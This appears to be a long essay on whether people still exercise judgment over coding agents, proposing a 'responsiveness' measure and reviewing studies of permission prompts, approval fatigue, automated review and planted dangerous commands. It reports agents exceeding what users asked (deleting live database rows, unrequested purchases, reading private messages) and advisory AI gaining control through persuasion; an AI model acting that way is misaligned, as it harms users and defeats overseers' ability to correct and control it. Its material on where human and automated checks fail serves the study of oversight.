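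Random reversals affect what happens, so counting them fits Douer and Meyer's aim of measuring causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to the outcome. In their main application, they also assume a rational user who knows how reliable the machine is. Such a user departs from a recommendation only because of their own information or preferences, so there is no noise to count. The problem arises when someone applies the score to real people and treats it as their share of the judgment.

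That main application is a weapon system that classifies what it detects as a target or not, with an operator who decides whether to engage. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's score falls below 20%, and if it is three times as good, the score is close to 0. This holds even for an ideal operator who has the last word, uses every piece of information well and never gets bored. Leaving timing aside, the score is the same whether the operator must authorize an attack or can only abort it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because people contribute much only when they have knowledge or abilities the machine lacks.

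The operator's share recovers somewhat when the operator and the machine weigh wrongful attacks against missed targets differently. With a machine three times as discerning as the operator, a large enough difference raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The operator is no better at telling targets from non-targets, but has reason not to accept the machine's trade-offs. A developer who minds losing the shop's money more than the agent's makers expected has a similar reason not to accept the agent's trade-offs.

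The measure has further problems with coding agents. If the agent makes no mistakes for a month, a developer who checks every recommendation and one who checks none will both follow them all and score 0. Permission prompts can produce the opposite extreme. If an analyst records the agent's output only as "go ahead", that output never varies, so it can't predict the developer's response. A developer who refuses one prompt in a hundred at random then scores 1, while the score of a developer who never refuses is undefined (0 divided by 0). Recording more about each request would help, but the analyst would have to decide which details to record. Douer and Meyer also assume that the pattern of behavior is stable over time, and warn that learning can break this assumption.

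They contrast their measure with an older one based on whether a person's choice was pivotal. The older measure gives a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's choice made a difference. Suppose the shop pays a refund when two of three reviewers approve, and all three do. One reviewer's refusal would change nothing unless another had also refused, so *N* is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2. If the developer is the only reviewer, *N* is 0 and the score is 1, even if the developer approved the plan without reading it.

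A hurried developer who follows every plan therefore scores 0 on entropy, because they never stop the refunds, but gets full marks on pivotality, because they could have. To judge whether the AI is still a tool, we need to know instead whether the developer would have stopped the refunds once there was a reason to.

### A criterion based on reasons

Repairing these measures leads to the following criterion, which is a new proposal and not one that any of these authors makes:

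**An AI serves as a tool for a given decision to the extent that the outcome would change if the person had good reason to decide otherwise.**

A good reason here is a fact that, given the person's goals, favors a choice other than the AI's. For example, if some customers meant to buy twice, that is a good reason not to refund them. The comparison is of what the person would do in response to the same conclusion from the AI. It applies to one decision at a time, so the same AI can be a tool for choosing a remedy but not for deciding about refunds.

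Over many cases, we can estimate how far a person meets the criterion by subtracting one rate from another:

```
responsiveness = P(person reverses the AI | good reason to)
               − P(person reverses the AI | no good reason to)
```

The subtraction removes the credit for noise. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations, half "refund" and half "keep", and gets 50 of each wrong. Four developers handle them differently:

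| Developer | Wrong ones reversed | Right ones reversed | Douer and Meyer's score | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Reverses only the mistakes | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Reverses everything | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0 | 0 |

The developer who reverses at random and the one who catches every mistake get the same entropy score, because both reverse 100 recommendations, spread evenly over the two kinds. But the first has 180 wrong outcomes and the second has none. The developer who reverses everything also scores 0 on entropy, since anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome.

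Unlike entropy, responsiveness can be measured only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. If the agent made no mistakes, the first term can't be calculated, and a researcher would have to plant flawed plans and see what the developer does with them. The formula also treats every mistake alike, so it needs the same weighting by stakes as counting did.

### Hard cases

The criterion is about decisions, so a pocket calculator is clearly a tool even though hardly anyone checks its answers and a wrong one would usually stand. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator to work out whether she can afford a bulk order relies on it completely for the arithmetic, but she can still decide against the order for other reasons. We accept that reliance because calculators are very reliable and a wildly wrong total tends to look wrong. A coding agent's refund plan is less reliable, and its serious mistakes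 are harder to spot.

Sometimes a good reason exists but the person has no way to see it. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models people and machines that each observe only some features of a case, so cases that share those features look identical to them. Of the 500 refunds the agent recommended, 450 were owed and 50 weren't. If the developer sees only the charges, all 500 look the same, and the best policy is to approve them all unless wrong refunds are much worse than missed ones. Reading the charges more carefully wouldn't help, but adding the list of orders to the display would let the same developer pick out the 50.

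The developer without the list should score 0. They arguably did everything possible and could see no reason to object, but the money still went out on the agent's conclusion alone. The criterion should therefore count reasons that exist, whether or not they are visible, and a low score may be the fault of the display. Where no display could help, as with Yudkowsky's protein that nobody can check, the person is relying on the machine's judgment however carefully they read its report.

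Greenwood and colleagues mainly study delegates, which are AI agents whose choices people don't review. In one of their examples, people let an agent book their personal travel but book business trips themselves, because the agent doesn't know enough about their employer's rules. The traveler's judgment affects which trips the agent books, but not any single booking it makes. A traveler who learned that the agent kept picking airports two hours away would stop using it. The agent is therefore a tool in the decision about which trips to delegate, but not in the individual bookings. Greenwood and colleagues show that designers who anticipate which trips people will delegate can do better by building an agent for those trips than by building the best all-round agent.

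An agent might also anticipate its user so well that it always does what the user would have had good reason to choose. It notices the second purchases and leaves them alone. Outcomes then follow the user's reasons very closely, but not through anything the user decides, which is why the criterion holds the AI's conclusion fixed. Such an agent would be excellent to have, but it wouldn't be a tool. The score measures where the judgment was made, so the result may still be good when the score is low.

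Responsiveness depends on the size of the reason. The driver who follows a phone's directions would brake before a lake but wouldn't change course because a road was slightly slower, so a single average over both cases would mislead. Timing also matters, because a developer who finds the mistake an hour after the refunds have gone out can no longer act on it. For the same reason, an off-switch gives an observer little control over actions that take a second and can't be undone.

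The criterion for whether an agent is a tool has to name a person as well as a decision, because the person whose reasons determine the outcome may not be the one using the agent. Suppose a manager has set a rule that blocks any refund over $20, and would change the limit if they learned it was too high or too low. The outcome for refunds above $20 depends on the manager's judgment, so the agent is the manager's tool for those decisions, even when the developer using it approves everything without reading it.

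Persuasion is the hardest case. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that systems confined to giving advice can still gain control through persuasion, badly calibrated advice or people's overreliance. If the agent talks the developer out of a sound objection, the criterion gives a clear result, because the developer had a good reason to object and the outcome didn't change. But suppose that after months of working with the agent, the developer comes to care more about closing tickets quickly than about the shop's money. The refund plan is fine by these new aims, so the developer has no reason to object.

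We could judge reasons by the aims the developer had before using the agent. That would expose the change, but it would also count against an AI that had taught the developer something. A developer who learns from the agent that delayed refunds drive customers away may rightly come to care more about speed. To tell these cases apart, we need a view about which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate, and the criterion doesn't include one.

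## Who makes the decisions when people work with coding agents

In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic also counted who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This count resembles the one for the payment job and has the same weaknesses, but it covers real jobs, and enough of them to show how people usually divide the work.

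### How Anthropic counted the decisions

A classifier listed every meaningful decision in each session's transcript, labeled it as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. This gave each session two scores, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That describes the averages fairly, but it leaves out the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made, which may include expensive ones like the refunds.

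Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, but the number varied with who made the decisions. It took about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The number of actions an agent takes after a prompt is a poor guide to whose judgment it is following. Users who knew more about the task set off longer runs, with about 12 actions per prompt for experts and 5 for novices. A run can be long because a vague request left much of the planning to the agent, or because a precise one gave it everything it needed to carry on.

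### Expertise and success

Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. The rating applies to the task rather than the person's career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when the script gets a case wrong.

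A session counted as a "verified success" if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal, and there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
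| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be nearly enough. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

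The success rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job. The action counts in the table are unadjusted, and they show 140% more actions for experts than for novices (12 versus 5). After similar adjustments, each of the four steps from novice to expert is associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41%.

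The link between expertise and success may also result partly from the method, because both ratings come from the same transcript. For example, a user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, that also counts as evidence of success.

### What the count leaves out

It is hard to check whether a classifier has assigned a decision to the right party. Anthropic compared some of its labels with automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But noticing that a file changed is much easier than working out who chose the approach. The classifiers also agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, though two models could make the same mistake. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to settle whether the classifiers are right.

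Even a better classifier wouldn't help with approvals, because the transcript doesn't show whether the developer read the plan. The list may also omit decisions that neither the developer nor the agent mentions.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, using transcripts that outsiders can't read. It has a commercial interest in finding that people stay in charge while Claude does more for them. This makes independent evidence more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the figures.

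The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that people also make substantial use of Claude Code without interacting with it, for example when a script starts the agent overnight. In such runs, the user can make decisions only before the job begins, so including them would probably lower users' share of the planning.

Anthropic didn't weight the decisions by their stakes, which is the biggest gap for the question of judgment. The measure of success doesn't make up for this. In the payment job, the tests passed and the hurried developer accepted the result, so that session could easily have counted as a verified success while the shop was losing money.

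### More automatic approval, but more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people oversee an agent while it works. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, so Claude never had to stop for permission. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the work that follows), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

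The two trends are compatible because interrupting can replace approving. A new user who has to approve each edit can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Once a user has turned the prompts off, they can stop that edit only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

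Some arithmetic shows how much this explanation has to carry. Suppose sessions with and without automatic approval contain equal numbers of turns, and experience changes nothing except how often people choose each kind. To raise interruptions from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when approval was automatic and only 1% when it wasn't:

```
new users:          0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
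experienced users:  0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%
```

Something else was probably changing too, although a gap that wide is possible. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the trend may just be people changing a setting they hadn't chosen.

The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day. Someone who uses an agent that much may have been comfortable with automatic approval in the first week.

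More interruptions don't necessarily mean more mistakes caught, either. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, only 32% were users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Stopping an agent because it is slow doesn't reverse any of its conclusions, so it wouldn't raise a developer's responsiveness.

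Claude also stops by itself. Anthropic found that it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This leaves a planning decision to the user, although Claude has already picked the options.

The February study tried to estimate what was at stake, using nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic couldn't link the actions into whole sessions,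 so these estimates can't be used to weight the decisions in the June count.

### What independent logs add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a program that records their sessions and marks whether a person or an agent wrote each line of the finished code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so it offers an outside check on Anthropic's findings, although developers who publish their sessions are probably not typical.

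In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, which is often called vibe coding. In 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months.

Vibe coders still made decisions, even though the agent wrote the code. Users objected to what the agent had done, or reported that it had failed, in about 46% of their prompts, and the rate hardly depended on who was writing the code. Baumann and colleagues classed 36.7% of the vibe-coding sessions as the work of "expert nitpickers", who keep a stable goal and correct the agent in detail. This supports Ru's point that a person can steer work without carrying it out.

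This doesn't show that the developers steered the agent well. A developer can report a failure by pasting in an error message without looking at the code. Vibe coders also kept 65% of what the agent wrote, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work might have been better in those sessions or the developers less careful. An automated security scan gives a reason to suspect that the developers were less careful. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 in code written entirely by people. The tasks may also have differed, so the scan isn't conclusive.

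In the logs, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them for clarification, the reverse of what Anthropic reported. Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it was writing. The two groups of users differ, and the definitions may too, since Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes asking for test results and passwords as well as clarifying vague requests. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs, it would be unwise to rely on Claude to notice when a decision belongs to the user.

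### Setting limits and planning

Logs don't show what developers were trying to achieve when they supervised agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews about this with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did. They described four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and checking the result. The interviewers had asked what people did before, during and after a run, so this division partly reflects their questions.

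All 17 agreed that agents need limits, but they differed in how much effort they put into setting them. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings and hadn't looked into changing them.

A later survey found similar differences on a larger scale. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how much independence they gave an agent in 11 activities, from planning to writing documentation. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. The rest had no single explanation, and may partly reflect developers trusting agents with different activities. Still, if developers were matching their supervision to the stakes, the activity would probably matter more.

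Many developers say they put most of their effort into planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers started from a scheme by Thomas Sheridan, whose work on automated machinery also underlies the older scales of automation. In Sheridan's scheme, a supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands for the machine. With coding agents, these two steps had largely merged, because the agent could act directly on a plan in ordinary English.

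Park and colleagues also analyzed 102 discussions on Reddit, where developers described planning carefully so that they would have less to watch and correct later. Some listed the files an agent could change and what it must leave alone. Others broke the work into small pieces, each with its own test of whether it was finished. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites an observation of 19 developers using the coding tool Cursor. Those who split a task into parts succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole task at once.

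But developers often plan with an agent's help. Some on Reddit had the agent interview them until nothing was unclear, and others had two models criticize each other's plans until they agreed. This makes the 70% figure harder to interpret, because a developer who picks one of three remedies Claude suggested has made a planning decision but may never have learned of a fourth that would have suited the shop better.

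### Watching the agent and checking its work

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Park and colleagues found people leaving agents alone for longer, and added a stage called "Wait" to Sheridan's scheme to describe this period. Some developers used the time to supervise other agents, and one watched YouTube.

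In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers therefore mostly intervene to take back decisions about what to do and how to do it. This is encouraging if the aim is for people to keep control of planning, but less so if they are also expected to prevent disasters.

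In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) directly measured how much time developers spent watching a coding agent by recording the screens of ten experienced developers in March 2026. The developers used GitHub Copilot to add features to a golf tournament application that none of them had seen before. Four did well on the automated tests and could also explain their work, and they spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent. Four others did poorly on both and spent 11% of the session watching. With so few people, this only hints at a link between watching and doing well, and one developer who watched for 38% of the session passed few tests.

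Dhanorkar's interviewees talked most about checking the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Many took shortcuts. They skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, assumed that it had followed its plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the payment job, each of these shortcuts would have let the refunds through, because the agent did follow its plan and the tests didn't check whether customers were owed the money.

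Some developers on Reddit had other agents check the work, often using a model from a different company in the hope that it would miss different errors. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't increase the developer's share of the judgment unless the second agent brings difficult choices back to a person.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. Even a line-by-line review of the code would come too late to stop refunds that the agent had already sent.

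*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing responsiveness, though its agent operates a web browser rather than writing code. It reports three studies, each with 12 people. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but they were not meaningfully better at judging whether the final answer was correct, and those who missed an error felt surer that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

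### Where developers' accounts and the logs disagree

The careful planning that developers describe is hard to find in records of their work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in those sessions rarely specified a task at the start. They refined their requests over time and left some of the work of understanding and checking the code to the agent. The interviewed developers were mostly heavy users, who may plan more than others. The meaning of "planning" also varies, since Dhanorkar and colleagues use it to include repeated prompting. But a developer who works out the goal by reacting to what the agent has built is in a weaker position than one who set it beforehand, because the agent's first attempt may influence what seems worth asking for.

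Developers report less delegation than appears in the logs. In a 2026 report on coding trends, Anthropic wrote that developers use AI in roughly 60% of their work but feel able to "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their tasks. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, the agent wrote virtually all the code in 41% of sessions. Both may well be true, since someone who keeps correcting an agent is unlikely to say they have fully delegated the job, even if they write none of the code.

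People can also be wrong about their own work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up, when they had taken 19% longer. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the result is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask people to judge themselves. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares survey answers with logs from developers' editing software. About 82% of those surveyed said they had become more productive, while the logs showed deletions growing much faster among AI users than among other developers. Deleting more isn't necessarily bad, but it could mean a good deal of reworking that a question about productivity wouldn't reveal.

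Logs can also make a developer's supervision seem more careful than it was. One developer whom Qiao and colleagues recorded passed 112 of the 136 tests and asked the agent to check its work in almost 30% of prompts. But when the researchers asked for an explanation of the solution, the developer replied, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

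## Whether approving an agent's action counts as judging it

A permission prompt looks like the clearest example of a human decision in a coding session, since the action doesn't happen until a person approves it. If approving an action counts as judging it, then someone who approves every action is in charge of all of them, and a coding agent in Manual mode is effectively a tool.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscriptions. In support of the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

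The 97% approval rate proves little unless we know what people do when a command is dangerous. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Some users had stopped deciding case by case. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving certain commands in advance, and many of these rules covered Python or another interpreter, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

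Plans are easier to judge than commands. In the payment job, the plan might contain the sentence "refund equal charges made within an hour", while the later prompt to approve sending the money might show only `python3 fix_charges.py`. Rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary step in working one out, as it was for the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who planned together with their agents. The 39% therefore suggests that people bring their own views to plans, but we can't tell from it whether they rejected the bad ones, because nobody recorded which plans were flawed.

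### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran the necessary test for individual commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

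The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the review allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Review blocked it | Review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
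| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a team uses both checks and stops any command that either of them blocks:

```
review alone:       937 / 1,053 = 89.0%
review and person:  943 / 1,053 = 89.6%
```

The person alone catches 143 commands, and adding the review brings that to 943, which raises the share caught by 76 percentage points. Adding the person to the review raises the share by 0.6 points.

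The testers also did worse on the commands that the review missed, which were the ones the team most needed them to catch. They blocked only 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the review would have stopped. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. A command that looks ordinary to the reviewing model may also look ordinary to a person.

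This experiment comes close to measuring responsiveness, the difference between how often a person reverses the AI when there is good reason to and when there isn't. A clearly dangerous command is a good reason to refuse, and the testers refused 13.6% of such commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones, but ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, which would put responsiveness at about 0.11. This figure is rough because it combines two groups of people, but it is so close to zero that an agent whose user approves each command is barely a tool for those decisions.

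Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is hardly above the rate at which users refuse prompts in general. The automated review's block rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. But we would expect a decline like this from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much.

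### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the product. It reports that users of automated review on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the case against constant approval convincing. But he pointed out that the review would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

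The testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt than someone in a test environment built for the study. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a prompt, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to people protecting their own work.

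It also compares automated review with typical approval, not with careful approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The review let 17% of them through. Anthropic said that switching to automated review was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

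The evidence on real harm is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. These are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the ranking could be reversed across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatically reviewed ones, the flagged sessions would include about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automatically reviewed ones. Users also choose their own mode, and may choose differently for riskier work.

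### Why people approve what they shouldn't

Independent studies support the general finding, although none repeats the experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% of those said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

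*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. A user who does this to dismiss one prompt also gives up the decision about every later command the permission covers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to a conflict in the overseer's role, since the person who has to stop the agent also wants the job finished. They argue that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, and that designers leave nearly all the oversight work to users without giving them the means to do it.

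Besides fatigue, another cause is that many prompts leave out what a person would need to know. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything.

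Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people decide when the prompt tells them more. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, and nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts, and their results allow us to calculate responsiveness:

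| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Responsiveness | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 0.37 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 57% | 10% | 0.47 | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 0.55 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 76% | 14% | 0.62 | 33 seconds |

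The fullest prompts made people much better judges without making them refuse everything. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. Organizing those facts added only a small gain, which could be due to chance.

Even the group with the shortest prompts did far better than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half of the actions were harmful, so these volunteers soon had cause to expect trouble, unlike a developer who has approved 60 harmless commands in a row. People need a reason to look at the information as well as the information itself. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command in front of them, so a lack of information can't explain their result.

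In one experiment, people were no stricter when an AI reviewer handled the routine actions and asked them only about the doubtful ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this design among others with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. A second group decided on only the ten actions that the AI reviewer had picked out, which included all seven, and approved 46% of the seven.

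Not all of these approvals were careless. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling, so they must have been reading the requests. They seem to have asked whether an action was useful or harmless rather than whether anyone had requested it. That is still a judgment, and it may be a good one for a $12 travel insurance policy. An approval rate alone therefore can't distinguish people who approve requests without reading them from people who read them and have no objection.

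The participants also reported feeling in control, whichever design they used, but that feeling is a poor guide to actual control. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people small Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

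People who fixed the defect took almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Measuring supervision by keystrokes, prompts and clicks would therefore underestimate how much of it they did.

People also seemed more likely to fix a hidden defect when it came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed. They fixed it 12 times out of 24 in that case, but once out of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, though these numbers are small.

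### Asking at better moments

A designer could respond by asking for approval less often and at better times. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. Checking every step takes too long, but if people check only at the end, one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The paper's model places checks where they should minimize total time, including time spent finding and repairing errors. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took about 13.5% less time. These results concern speed and preference, so they don't settle whether people judge better at a well-timed check than at a badly timed one.

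Developers seem to want something similar. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. They then built an agent, also called Hedwig, that learns when to ask from the developer's earlier decisions. After the developer approves several changes to one part of the code, the agent starts making similar changes there without asking.

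An approval given without reading the proposal looks the same as any other. In their evaluation, Shukla and colleagues had Hedwig infer that a developer wanted fewer check-ins once that developer had approved at least 90% of its proposals. The average Claude Code user approves permission prompts at a rate well above that. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes and lets them withdraw a permission, which should help. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may be a result of fatigue. An agent that made this mistake would check in less often with users who had stopped reading its proposals carefully.

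### A third member of the team

When a permission prompt appears, the developer is supposed to compare the agent's command with what they wanted. Automated review gives that comparison to a second model. In the terms of distributed cognition, this moves one step of the team's thinking to a new component. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude as making permission decisions on the user's behalf.

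As in the cockpit, it matters where the reviewer's information comes from. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. The pilots' weight display was also independent of the speed card they were checking. A developer who approves a plan after reading the agent's own account of it has no such protection.

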